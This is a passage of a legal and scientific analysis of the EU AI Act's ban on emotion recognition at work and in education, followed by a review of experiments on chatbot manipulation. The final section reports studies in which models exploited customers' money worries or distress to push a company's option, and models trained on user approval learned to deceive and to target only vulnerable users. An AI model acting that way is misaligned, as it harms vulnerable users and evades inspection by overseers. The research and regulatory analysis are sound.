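Sources disagree on whether the ban covers systems that infer intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of software that detects from an employee's face during video calls that they intend to resign. An intention to resign is not an emotion, though emotions may accompany it. The Commission reads the ban as covering "emotions or intentions", and Wolters Kluwer agrees. The Future of Privacy Forum says the ban appears to exclude intentions, because Article 5(1)(f) does not mention them.

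The Future of Privacy Forum wrongly adds that Recital 44 does not mention intentions either. The recital refers to systems that infer "emotions or intentions" when it describes the risks, as the call-centre software company Genesys notes in its help page *How does the EU emotion AI ban affect customer sentiment analysis*. But the recital mentions only the "emotional state" of individuals when it describes what the law should prohibit, so the Future of Privacy Forum's conclusion still holds.

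It also has the better argument from the text. The legislators listed emotions and intentions separately in Article 3(39), and Parliament's draft of that definition also included "thoughts" and "states of mind". Since the ban mentions only emotions, a court will probably assume that the legislators left out intentions deliberately.

The dispute often makes no difference, because systems tend to infer an emotion first and then use it to infer an intention. In one of the Commission's examples, a system infers from a student's voice or gestures that the student is furious and about to become violent, and inferring the fury is enough to bring it under the ban. The dispute does matter for a system that estimates from facial movements how likely an employee is to resign, without first inferring an emotion. An authority that fined an employer for using such a system would risk losing in court, though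 the system would still count as high-risk.

### Where work and education begin and end

The Commission interprets "workplace" as any physical or virtual space where people carry out tasks for an employer or another organisation, such as an office, shop, museum, car or video call. These people can be employees, contractors, trainees or volunteers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch data protection authority includes people working from home.

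The Commission reads the ban as also covering job applicants. The ban refers to the "areas" of workplace and education, and Recital 44 to "situations related to" them, wording that can include people who do not yet have a workplace. The imbalance of power that justifies the ban is at least as great in a job interview as at work, because a candidate who refuses to let software analyse their face may not get the job.

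Reporting only a team's overall mood does not avoid the ban. The Commission would prohibit software that monitors the emotional tone of video calls by analysing participants' voices and faces, even if the aim is to prevent conflict. It distinguishes this from crowd control systems that measure the general noise and mood in a place without inferring any particular person's emotions.

The ban does not protect customers, but they often share a space with staff. A system that looks for aggressive behaviour in a football stadium will also film the security guards. The Commission accepts that deployers cannot completely avoid this, and treats such systems as outside the ban because their primary objective is not to assess employees. Deployers must still use safeguards and make sure that employees suffer no disadvantage. The text of the ban makes no exception based on a system's primary objective,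 but the Commission's reading is reasonable. Otherwise, the ban would cover most emotion recognition in staffed public places, which the legislators chose to regulate as high-risk.

A call centre could rate its agents by how angry their callers sound. The ban would not apply, because the software infers only the callers' emotions, even though the agents bear the consequences.

"Education institutions" include public and private institutions at every level, online or in person, as well as vocational schools and continuing training. The Commission also applies the ban to applicants for admission. Education authorities normally accredit such institutions, and a key feature is that they can award certificates. A hobby app that teaches Spanish and recognises emotions therefore falls outside the ban, but a school may not require its pupils to use it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Guidelines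 add "training institutions", which the Act does not mention in this ban. The addition probably changes little, because the workplace ban already covers training that an employer organises for its staff.

### Medical and safety reasons

The Commission interprets both exceptions narrowly. It limits therapeutic uses to medical devices with CE marking, which manufacturers use to declare that a product meets EU requirements. It also accepts systems that help employees or students with autism, or that improve accessibility for people who are blind or deaf. These examples do not fit the CE-marking rule well, because an app that describes facial expressions to a blind user need not be a medical device. They also involve reading the emotions of one person, such as a colleague with no medical need, to help another.

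Software that detects burnout or depression among staff does not qualify for the medical exception, because the Commission classes it as monitoring general well-being, along with measuring job satisfaction or motivation. The phrase "medical reasons" does not obviously exclude such software, since depression is an illness. A better justification is that an employer who learns that someone is depressed can use the information against them. The Commission says that doctors who use emotion recognition to examine patients are outside the ban. If a company doctor offers staff a voluntary test and tells the employer nothing, the Guidelines can be read as either banning or allowing it, and a court might well allow it.

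The safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, so a shop cannot rely on it to prevent theft. An employer may not generally monitor its staff's stress or boredom, but the Commission makes an exception where stress or poor concentration would pose a specific danger, for example to someone operating dangerous machinery or handling dangerous chemicals. Burnout also damages health, but a distracted machine operator may be about to suffer an injury that an immediate warning can prevent.

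Even then, the monitoring must be strictly necessary and proportionate, with limits on its duration, scale and the people it covers. The employer must check whether a less intrusive method would work, and its own business needs do not count as a reason for monitoring. The Commission suggests getting a reasoned, written expert opinion first. At a chemical plant, this could mean monitoring only the workers who handle the dangerous substance, only while they handle it, and only if automatic shut-off valves or shorter shifts would not solve the problem. The employer could not use the data to assess the workers' performance.

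Schools might invoke the safety exception to detect violence. EPIC (2024), a privacy research centre in Washington, describes American schools that installed microphones to detect aggression. In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica analysed one such detector, which its makers had trained in a Dutch pub district, and found that coughing, cheering and loud laughter triggered it. A European school that used software to infer pupils' anger would need the safety exception, and a detector that mistakes a cough for a threat could hardly be necessary or proportionate. If the device reported only that someone had screamed, the school could argue that it merely detected an obvious expression.

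Member states may go further than the Act to protect workers. The Commission notes that a national law could forbid emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes, and that collective agreements may also be more favourable to workers.

### The allowance for training

The Guidelines also allow some emotion recognition for training, although the Act mentions no such exception. A call centre may use it for an employee's personal training if the results do not reach those responsible for human resources and have no effect on assessment, promotion or the working relationship. An educational institution may use it in role-play, for example to train actors or teachers, if the results cannot influence a student's evaluation or certificate.

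The allowance fits the ban's purpose. If the main concern is that employers and schools have power over people, feedback that only the trainee sees does little harm. An acting student who practises looking furious is also displaying the emotion on purpose, so the software arguably does not infer what the student feels.

The Commission's allowance for training is hard to justify from the text of the Act. A call centre that analyses its agents' voices for anger is using an AI system to infer emotions in the workplace, and training is neither a medical nor a safety reason. The ban does not require harm, so it is legally irrelevant that the employee faces no consequences. The Commission itself says the two existing exceptions should be read narrowly, so it is odd to add a third. A court that followed the wording of the Act would probably reject the allowance, at least for call centres.

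The conditions are also difficult to meet. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a legal blog post, considers sentiment analysis of calls by a sales team trying to reach its month-end target. Suppose the software analyses the sales staff's voices for training, and the team leader sees the results. Even if nobody in human resources has them, the team leader may influence bonuses and promotions, and cannot easily forget who sounded discouraged. An employer that wants to rely on the allowance should show the results only to the trainee, or to a coach who reports to nobody in the company. If a court later disagreed with the Commission, the employer could still argue for a lower fine because it had followed official guidance in good faith.

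### Cases that differ in one fact

The following pairs come from the Commission's examples or follow directly from them.

| Setting | Outside the ban | Under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Voice analysis in a call centre | Detects callers' anger | Detects agents' anger |
| Cameras in a supermarket | Look for customers about to commit a robbery | Track whether staff are happy |
| Software that monitors typing | Analyses the words | Analyses the rhythm |
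| Camera on a newsreader | Counts smiles | Concludes that the newsreader is happy |
| Eye tracking in an online exam | Checks whether the student looks at forbidden material | Also detects anxiety |
| Language app with emotion recognition | A learner chooses it privately | A school requires it |
| Stress monitoring at work | Protects someone who operates dangerous machinery | Follows stress levels in an ordinary office |
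| Role-play for trainee teachers | Results cannot affect certification | Results can affect certification |

The last row depends on the training allowance, so its middle column is the least certain. The stress example is lawful only if the employer also meets the conditions of the safety exception.

### What happens to products already on sale

Wolters Kluwer names HireVue, Cognisess, Emotiv and Cogito among the companies that have developed, or claim to have developed, technology to analyse employees' emotional or mental states. Such products use facial expressions, speech, posture or brain activity, and recruitment is one of their most common uses. Employers in the EU may no longer use software to infer from a candidate's face or voice how enthusiastic they feel. The ban does not cover software that assesses a transcript of the candidate's answers.

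Some suppliers of call-centre software argue that their products only analyse words. Genesys takes this position on its sentiment analysis. *EU Artificial Intelligence Act 2024*, a statement by the supplier EdgeTier, says that the company's "Agent Empathy" feature checks whether agents use recommended customer-care phrases in transcripts of calls, chats and emails. The Commission reads the ban as covering only systems that use biometric data, which would leave this feature outside it. If a court dropped the biometric condition, EdgeTier would have a second defence, because checking whether someone used a sympathetic phrase does not show what they felt.

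Product names are a poor guide to whether the ban covers a feature. CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* warns that suppliers use labels such as "sentiment", "frustration", "tone" and "empathy" for functions that are not interchangeable. A buyer has to find out whether an "empathy score" comes from the agent's words or the sound of the agent's voice. *EU AI Act Shock*, from the trade publication UC Today, predicts that this distinction between words and voice will decide who gets fined.

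MorphCast, which makes emotion recognition software, prohibits customers from using its products in ways that the Act bans, and leaves them responsible for complying. It also states that its core technology was on the market before the Act entered into force and has not substantially changed since. That may help with the high-risk rules, but not with the ban, which does not exempt older systems. A contractual prohibition helps a supplier more if the supplier also checks how customers use its products, because the Commission expects suppliers to consider foreseeable misuse.

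In their statements, these companies mainly explain why their products remain lawful. The statements provide little evidence that the ban has led suppliers to redesign anything, though a company may have removed a feature without announcing it.

According to EPIC, the Ecole Supérieure de Gestion, a business school in Paris, used eye tracking and facial analysis in 2017 to judge whether students were paying attention to online classes, and notified both the student and the professor when a student was not. The Commission would now prohibit this. Exam software such as Respondus, which flags "suspicious" head and body movements, is more likely to be lawful because it need not infer an emotion. If the ban covers intentions, however, a student could argue that software which interprets a movement as an attempt to cheat infers an intention. The Commission does not draw that conclusion in its eye-tracking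 example, which suggests that its own reading of "intentions" has limits.

### The Dutch consultation and later guidance

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), asked for views on the ban on 31 October 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on the use of AI systems for emotion recognition* reports that the AP planned to use the responses to develop guidance. The AP had already set out a provisional reading of the ban. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, this reading covered systems that determine emotions or intentions as well as those that infer them. The AP also interpreted the ban as covering recruitment, admissions and distance learning, so it anticipated much of what the Commission later wrote in the Guidelines.

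Some respondents wanted a wider ban. Amnesty International (2025) and eight other organisations, including the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, asked for a ban that also applied outside workplaces and education. EPIC argued for a ban in all contexts. The AP cannot grant these requests by interpreting the Act, because the legislators deliberately limited the ban to two areas.

The AP's summary of the responses appeared on 20 February 2025 (PONT Data&Privacy, *Responses and next steps call ban emotion recognition in workplace*, 2025). *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban* (Werner, 2025) reports three main concerns: the growing use of the technology, the vague boundaries between emotions, intentions and physical states, and the two conflicting definitions of biometric data. Respondents were unsure whether an employer could analyse faces for fatigue or stress.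 Werner also writes that respondents found the Commission's Guidelines too vague, but this is doubtful because the consultation closed in December 2024, before the Guidelines came out in February 2025.

The Guidelines answered the question about fatigue and, indirectly, the one about stress. They did less to resolve the conflict over biometric data, which the Commission addresses in a footnote. The AP said it would work with other European authorities on interpretation and with fellow Dutch regulators on enforcement. The web guide by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur also covers the ban.

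In July 2025, the AP called emotion recognition dubious and risky, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *AP emoties herkennen met AI dubieus en risicovol*. The AP's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, rejected the idea that everyone experiences an emotion in the same way. Wolfsen also asked whether the technology is ethically desirable at all, including in the many settings where it remains legal.

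## How well can machines read emotions, and does the ban depend on it?

Wolfsen objects that emotion recognition may not work, and that it may be undesirable even if it does. *Recital 44* gives the same two reasons for the ban. It cites the "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" of such systems, and it calls them intrusive in settings where employers and schools already have power over people. Better software would weaken the objection about reliability, but it could make the intrusion worse.

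### Reliability, specificity and generalisability

These three terms come from psychological measurement. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), an influential review, applied them to faces. A facial movement is a reliable sign of anger if people usually make it when they are angry, and a specific sign if they rarely make it otherwise. It is generalisable if both findings hold across different studies, situations and populations. The review adds a fourth criterion, validity, which the recital leaves out. To meet it, researchers must show that the person really was angry.

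In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett estimates that angry people scowl about 25% of the time and adds that people also scowl when they are not angry. Suppose that cameras in a call centre record 1,000 moments, and that the agents are angry in 100 of them and scowl in 10% of the other 900, perhaps because they are concentrating.

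| | Scowling | Not scowling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Not angry | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Over the 1,000 moments, software that detected every scowl and reported it as anger would raise 115 alarms, of which 25 (22%) would be right. It would also miss 75 angry moments. Its supplier could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 83.5%, because the software would classify 835 moments correctly, but software that never reported anger would score 90%. If the agents scowled in only 1% of the moments when they were not angry, 25 of 34 alarms (74%) would be right. An employer therefore needs to know the rate of false alarms, but Barrett and colleagues found that most published studies do not report it.

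### The 2019 review and its critics

Barrett and colleagues examined how people move their faces when they feel emotions and how others interpret those movements, concentrating on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The studies covered adults in industrialised countries and in small, remote societies, as well as infants, children and people blind from birth.

Barrett and colleagues' main figures come from a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the expected facial expression in 19% of emotional episodes, and its intensity correlated with the measured emotion at r = 0.32. They concluded that faces carry information, but nobody can diagnose an emotion from a facial movement alone.

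Posed faces match the stereotyped expressions of emotions better than spontaneous faces do. When researchers asked students in several countries to show how they would express an emotion, the students produced fairly similar faces for anger, fear and surprise. But in two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 fighters in the first and 25 of 119 in the second produced a "Duchenne" smile, which wrinkles the corners of the eyes and supposedly shows genuine happiness. All eight in the first study were interacting with someone at the time. Posed faces also vary when the situation is specific. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports that when actors responded to detailed scenarios, only their portrayals of fear, happiness and surprise were moderately reliable and specific.

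The evidence on culture is more limited. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured spontaneous facial movements during emotions in a small, remote society. Researchers had mostly asked people in such societies to label photographs. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, 65% of the Hadza participants labelled a scowling face as angry, but "angry" was also their most characteristic label for a wrinkled nose. They did no better than chance on four of the six faces.

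Defenders of basic emotion theory, which holds that certain emotions each have a distinctive signal, dispute this interpretation. Durán and Fernández-Dols, whose earlier meta-analysis supplied the 2019 figures, published a new analysis in 2021, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* It found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 between an emotion and its full predicted expression, or 0.23 if partial expressions also counted, and concluded that emotions and their predicted expressions do not reliably occur together. A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same data, noting that the association is 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology. It also argued that the analysis had wrongly excluded some studies, and that including them would strengthen the association.

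Both sides can be right because they use the data for different purposes. Durán and Fernández-Dols put the correlation between the intensity of an emotion and the intensity of its predicted expression at 0.30, so one accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. That is respectable support for a theory of why people make facial expressions, but a poor basis for a decision about one employee.

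Other defenders have revised the theory. Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, in *Debate*, accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression and also look for signals in the voice, gaze, posture and touch. A companion article to the 2019 review, summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, argues that people express more than 20 emotions in this way and that the expressions vary with culture and situation. A machine-learning study by Cowen and colleagues (abstract in Deric Bownds' MindBlog, *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, 2020) supports the idea that some expressions accompany similar events everywhere. If so, a system that combines face, voice and situation could do much better than one that only detects scowls. The 2019 review contains little about such systems, so they have to be judged on their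 own results.

### How well recent systems agree with observers

Most tests compare a system's answers with labels from people who looked at the same face or listened to the same voice. By that standard, machines can now match experts on some still images. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models that process both images and text on 2,500 computer-generated portraits, which four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. It measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For the five emotions on which the experts agreed most, agreement was 0.468 between two experts and 0.553 on average between a model and an individual expert.

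In an earlier evaluation with the same portraits, such models did hardly better than guessing. Hallmen and colleagues traced much of that failure to the prompt, which required a model to name exactly 25 emotions for every face. With a different prompt, one Google model's score rose from chance to 0.432. This gives sceptics reason to be careful with benchmarks that show AI failing at this task.

But the people in the portraits do not exist, so the models had learned to predict an expert's impression of a face rather than what anyone felt. The experts' impressions often differed, with an average agreement of only 0.20 across all 40 emotions.

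Systems recognise some emotions in videos much better than others. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Systems scored up to 0.94 for happiness but below 0.2 for disgust. An employer who bought the software to detect a particular emotion would not see this difference in an average across emotions.

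Machines recognise emotion in voices much better when the speech is acted. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) assembled 35 collections of recorded speech in 15 languages. After further training on each collection, one speech model reached an average F1 of 66.0 out of 100 on acted speech and 40.1 on more natural speech from podcasts, talk shows, television and online media. It scored 99.88 on one acted English collection with four speakers. A supplier could truthfully quote that last figure, even though the test hardly resembles a working day.

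The two kinds of collection also label emotions differently. The label for acted speech is usually the emotion the actor meant to express, while for natural speech it is the emotion listeners heard, and either may differ from what the speaker felt.

All the natural speech in VoxEmo is in English, Mandarin or Urdu, while the German, French, Italian, Spanish, Polish and Greek recordings are acted. An employer in Warsaw or Milan could therefore learn little from this benchmark about how well the software would recognise its staff's emotions. Before the extra training, prompting the same model to transcribe the speech improved its results on six of the seven natural collections, but not on the Urdu one. Zhang and colleagues link the Urdu result to the small share of less common languages in such models' training data.

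Combining signals helps when one of them is poor. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models on material with missing or damaged signals, such as blurred faces. When facial details were degraded, also removing the sound reduced one Google model's F1 score from 49.82 to 37.31. The best overall score was only 46.61. *EmoS* (2026) reports better results on 800 "high-confidence" samples, with 61.1% accuracy for Gemini-3 and 70.3% for a specially trained version of Qwen-3. Those samples presumably exclude many of the ambiguous cases a workplace camera would record.

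None of these tests included the strongest models now available, so the figures probably understate how well machines can read emotions. Several used models small enough to run on an ordinary server.

### How well they match what people feel

An employer or school that monitors emotions usually wants to know how people feel, not how they look to a stranger. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on podcast clips that listeners had labelled, then compared the models' answers with people's reports of their own feelings. The reports covered activation, from calm to excited, and valence, from negative to positive. On the study's scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

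For unscripted monologues, a speech model's activation ratings agreed with those of outside observers at 0.48 but with the speakers' own at only 0.03. The better models agreed with speakers on valence at about 0.3. The human observers had the same difficulty, as their ratings of individual segments showed no agreement with the speakers' on activation and agreement of 0.30 on valence. A model trained on observers' labels is unlikely to detect feelings that the observers missed. Additional training on speakers' own ratings from another collection raised agreement with speakers on activation to 0.13 at best.

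The models did much better when people talked about something important to them. Agreement on valence reached 0.8 for the most personally significant monologues and fell almost to zero for the least significant. A language model rated the significance of each monologue, so the line between significant and insignificant ones is rough. The pattern is still uncomfortable for anyone who wants to monitor staff, because software may detect little in routine calls and most in a conversation about a divorce or an illness, which an employee has good reason to keep from an employer.

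Context can correct some errors. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026) compared machine and human readings of 36 videos of people assembling and painting a wooden bird feeder while a robot handed them objects. An older system that classified faces often gave a negative reading where human observers saw someone focused or content. Two Gemini models, which described the whole scene, came much closer to the observers' descriptions. But when one of these models had to choose a single emotion from a list, as the older system did, its advantage on emotion was no longer statistically significant. Its remaining advantage came mainly from naming the objects in the scene more as the observers did, which is little evidence of progress in reading emotions.

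People also hide their feelings. EPIC points out that they may look calm or amused when they are angry, to avoid a conflict, and that expression differs between cultures and between people with different neurological conditions. It concludes that reading emotions from outward signs is probably impossible, which goes too far given the results for valence. Still, hidden feelings are a particular problem in call centres and shops, where sounding friendly is part of the job. Errors are also spread unevenly. If software is right about 95% of staff, the other 5% may be the same few people every day, for example those whose faces move less than average.

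### Does the ban depend on the science?

The ban does not legally depend on how well machines read emotions. Article 5(1)(f) contains no test of accuracy, so an employer can breach it however accurate its system is. A court can use a recital to interpret an article, but not to add a defence that the article leaves out.

Accuracy does matter under the medical and safety exception, because monitoring that does not work can hardly be necessary or proportionate. Suppliers may struggle to show that stress monitoring works, because stress is closer to activation than to valence, and El-Tawil and colleagues found that models could barely predict self-reported activation from speech or text. An employer that wants to monitor a crane operator's stress would need better evidence than a model's high score on acted voices. Heart rate or other bodily signals might provide it, but the study did not test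 them.

Weak science alone would justify a wider ban than the legislators adopted. Caso (2025), in *In the name of security (against science)*, regards the narrow scope as a dangerous reversal of the precautionary principle, under which authorities should act against serious risks before the science is certain. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the EU's data protection authorities had called AI that infers emotions "highly undesirable" and recommended a general ban with exceptions for health and research.

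The argument from power does not weaken as the software improves. An employee who is angry with a manager can normally keep a straight face. Accurate software would take that option away by revealing to the manager boredom, resentment or fear that the employee had chosen not to show. Inaccurate software harms employees differently, by making them adjust their faces and voices to whatever it recognises. Both kinds matter to the employee because the manager acts on the score. Wolters Kluwer names health and safety at work and data protection among the rights that such monitoring could violate.

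The Hungarian data protection authority reasoned similarly before the AI Act existed. In a 2022 case, it ordered Budapest Bank, which used AI to analyse the voices in its calls, to stop analysing emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the authority required a separate weighing of interests for employees because of their subordinate position. The authority therefore had a reason to object to the monitoring whether or not it worked.

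Managers and teachers also read faces, however, and nobody proposes to ban that. Barrett and colleagues found that people's judgements of emotion from faces also lack sufficient reliability and specificity. If software agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other, accuracy alone does not obviously justify banning the software while allowing the manager's hunch. The best reason to treat them differently is that software can record every minute and keep the results, while a manager sees an employee occasionally and forgets most of it. A numerical score may also look more objective than it is, and an employee who disputes it can offer only their own account of what they felt.

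This argument applies equally to software that analyses words, which is a problem for defenders of the ban's present scope. In the study by El-Tawil and colleagues, language models that read transcripts outperformed the speech model on self-reported valence at comparable levels of personal significance. *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models* (2026) adds that speech datasets differ in how far the words alone reveal an emotion, and that researchers have rarely measured this. Some apparent success at reading voices may therefore come from reading words. Yet the Commission leaves text analysis outside the ban, so an employer may lawfully use what could be the more revealing method.

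### The case for consent

The ban makes no exception for people who agree to be monitored, so it rules out some uses that look harmless or helpful. A nervous teacher might want software that tells them when they sound anxious, and a student might like an online tutor that detects frustration and explains a problem again. If the software were accurate and the user had chosen it freely, neither of the recital's reasons would apply strongly.

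There is some evidence that people like machines that respond to their emotions. Hong and colleagues had 40 participants pack bags of sweets with a service robot that deliberately stopped too far away during a delivery. In one condition the robot gave a fixed apology, and in the other it adapted the apology to the emotion Gemini inferred. Participants preferred the robot that adapted. But they were volunteers in a short experiment, and nobody could discipline them for the emotions they showed. The result supports using emotion recognition to improve how machines respond to people, but it is weak evidence that employees would accept the same analysis if their supervisor received a report.

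The usual reply is that consent is rarely free at work or in education. An employee may agree because they fear losing a promotion, and a student because refusing could look like an admission of cheating. If nine members of a team of ten agree to the monitoring, the manager will wonder what the tenth has to hide. Giving people more information on a consent form cannot solve this problem, because the pressure comes from their relationship with the employer or school. More accurate software may increase the pressure, since an employer has more to gain from a system that works.

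The reply is convincing where the employer or school sees the results, or even knows who has refused. It is much less convincing for a tool that employees can switch on privately, that stores the results on their own devices and that sends the employer no information, not even whether anyone uses it. Legislators could allow such tools without giving managers any new power. As a condition, they could require suppliers to show that the software's readings match what users say they feel, including users who speak the languages and work in the conditions it is sold for. Very few published tests measure that, so such an exception would admit few products today.

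## What have experiments shown about manipulation by AI systems?

A chatbot can influence people without reading their faces or voices, because it can work with what they write. Experiments can provide evidence on three conditions of the manipulation ban: technique, distortion and harm. To study technique, researchers can count the manipulative messages in a model's output. To find out how often those messages distort people's decisions, they need a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance to the chatbot or to a comparison group and then compares what they decide. A model that often produces manipulative messages may still rarely change what people decide. Serious harm is much harder to study than technique or distortion.

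### How often do chatbots try to manipulate people?

*DarkBench* (2025) is a set of 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of dark pattern in chatbots, including flattery and attempts to keep the user talking. Researchers ran it on 14 models and had other AI models judge the replies. The results can be used to compare models, but they do not show how often ordinary users encounter dark patterns, because the prompts were written to provoke them. *CogManip* (2026), a newer test with longer conversations, argues that safety tests that judge single replies cover little of the risk of manipulation.

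Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, added a proper comparison. They asked 15 models to choose between two options in everyday situations, such as a $150 travel voucher or a $420 refund for an airline customer. They kept the situations in which a model clearly preferred one option, then gave the model a hidden instruction, supposedly from the company running the chat, to get the customer to take the other. Half of the customers' messages disclosed a difficulty, such as having very little money, and the other half stated the opposite.

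The nine open models, which anyone can download, pushed the company's option in 13.9% of replies without the instruction and 54.1% with it. Three Gemini models did so in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies. A push may be ordinary salesmanship, so Jiang and colleagues separately counted replies that used the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure. One model advised taking the voucher, which was worth $270 less than the refund, and began its advice with "Considering how tight things are right now".

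They then measured how much the instruction increased such replies to customers in difficulty, and subtracted the increase for customers who had said the opposite. In the open models, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or money worries in this way. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies, so developers can largely prevent the behaviour.

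These results are strong evidence that the models used a manipulative technique. The basic instruction gave them only a goal and did not tell them to use the customer's distress to reach it. Such a systematic pattern could be enough under the Commission's reading of "purposefully", but a court that required human purpose might accept the company's reply that it had only asked for a sale. Where the customer is in financial trouble, an authority could also consider Article 5(1)(b). However, the customers were fictional, so the study cannot show that anyone would have taken the voucher.

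Results from one test are also a poor guide to results on another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that manipulation rates varied widely with the prompt and the scenario, and that the worst models on one task were not reliably the worst on the next. The most extreme rates occurred only when the instructions explicitly permitted manipulation, and companies do not typically give their chatbots such instructions. A regulator therefore has to test the product as the company runs it, including the company's own instructions.

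### Manipulation that nobody asked for

Training can make a model manipulative even when no company sets a commercial goal. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train models to earn approval from simulated users, much as a developer might train a model on thumbs-up ratings from a chat window. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get approval. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly towards everyone else.

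This makes the behaviour hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an inspector who samples 20 conversations at random has a 67% chance of missing them all (0.98²⁰). With 100 conversations, the chance is still 13%. An inspector who tests a chatbot with average users may also see nothing wrong, which supports the Commission's view that authorities may sometimes take the perspective of a specific individual.

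The experiment also shows that the Commission's concern about systems learning to manipulate by themselves is realistic. However, because the users were simulated, the study concerns only the technique and does not show how real people would have responded.

### Do persuasive chatbots change what people do?

Political persuasion is the best-studied kind of chatbot influence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that chatbots are now more persuasive than human experts in written conversations. Most of this research measures opinions, but the manipulation ban concerns decisions.

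Personalisation has produced conflicting results. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), an experiment with 900 people, GPT-4 had personal information about the people it debated. When GPT-4 and human debaters were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. The odds that a person would agree more after the debate were 81.2% higher with GPT-4 than with a human debater, but the margin of error was wide, from 26.0% to 160.7%.

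Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested personalisation on a much larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Models given personal information about the participant moved opinions only 0.43 points more, on a 100-point scale, than models without it. This is a better estimate of what personalisation adds than the figures from the GPT-4 debates, which compare a chatbot with people. But the information consisted of things like age, party and initial opinion. The experiments did not test a system that looks for someone's psychological weaknesses, which is what the Commission worries about.

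The researchers' instructions to the model mattered more. The model moved opinions by 8.34 points when told to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.60 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. For one model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect of conversations remained a month later. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so they could amount to deceptive techniques, even though packing a conversation with facts sounds like lawful persuasion.

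Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), a second team with some of the same members, measured behaviour in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. They recruited 14,779 British adults and instructed chatbots to persuade them to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. These conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with chatbot conversations about something neutral.

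The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 versions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause and only had to be persuaded to act. An authority therefore cannot infer from the size of a change in opinion whether a system distorts decisions.

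The second experiment also compared eight strategies. A chatbot that concentrated on information about the issue increased signing by 16.2 points. The other seven, which included emotional appeals, anticipated regret and gradually escalating commitments, averaged about 20, and a combination of all the strategies reached 23.7. Most of the effect appeared without psychological pressure, so an authority could not assume that a prohibited technique had caused a changed decision. Some of the other strategies, such as helping people plan when to act, would hardly count as manipulation.

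### An experiment with a real product

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a situation closer to ordinary commerce. They had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The last column shows how accurately participants identified the promoted books. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

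| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The second and third rows give the most useful comparison, because their chatbots differed only in whether the researchers had told them to persuade. That instruction raised the share of sponsored choices by 34 percentage points, so roughly a third of the participants took a decision they would not otherwise have taken. It is less certain that the chatbot also impaired their ability to make an informed decision, since a participant might have chosen a sponsored book after hearing good and accurate reasons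 to like it.

The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose, but *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less persuaded when they knew a chatbot was meant to persuade them. In that experiment, 1,500 people talked to a chatbot that argued for a political position, and the researchers varied only the disclosure. The results can both be right, because a reader who likes the sound of a novel may not care that someone paid to promote it, while a voter who learns that a chatbot is meant to change their mind has a reason to distrust all its arguments. A label that identifies a machine or an advert is weak evidence that a company has prevented manipulation.

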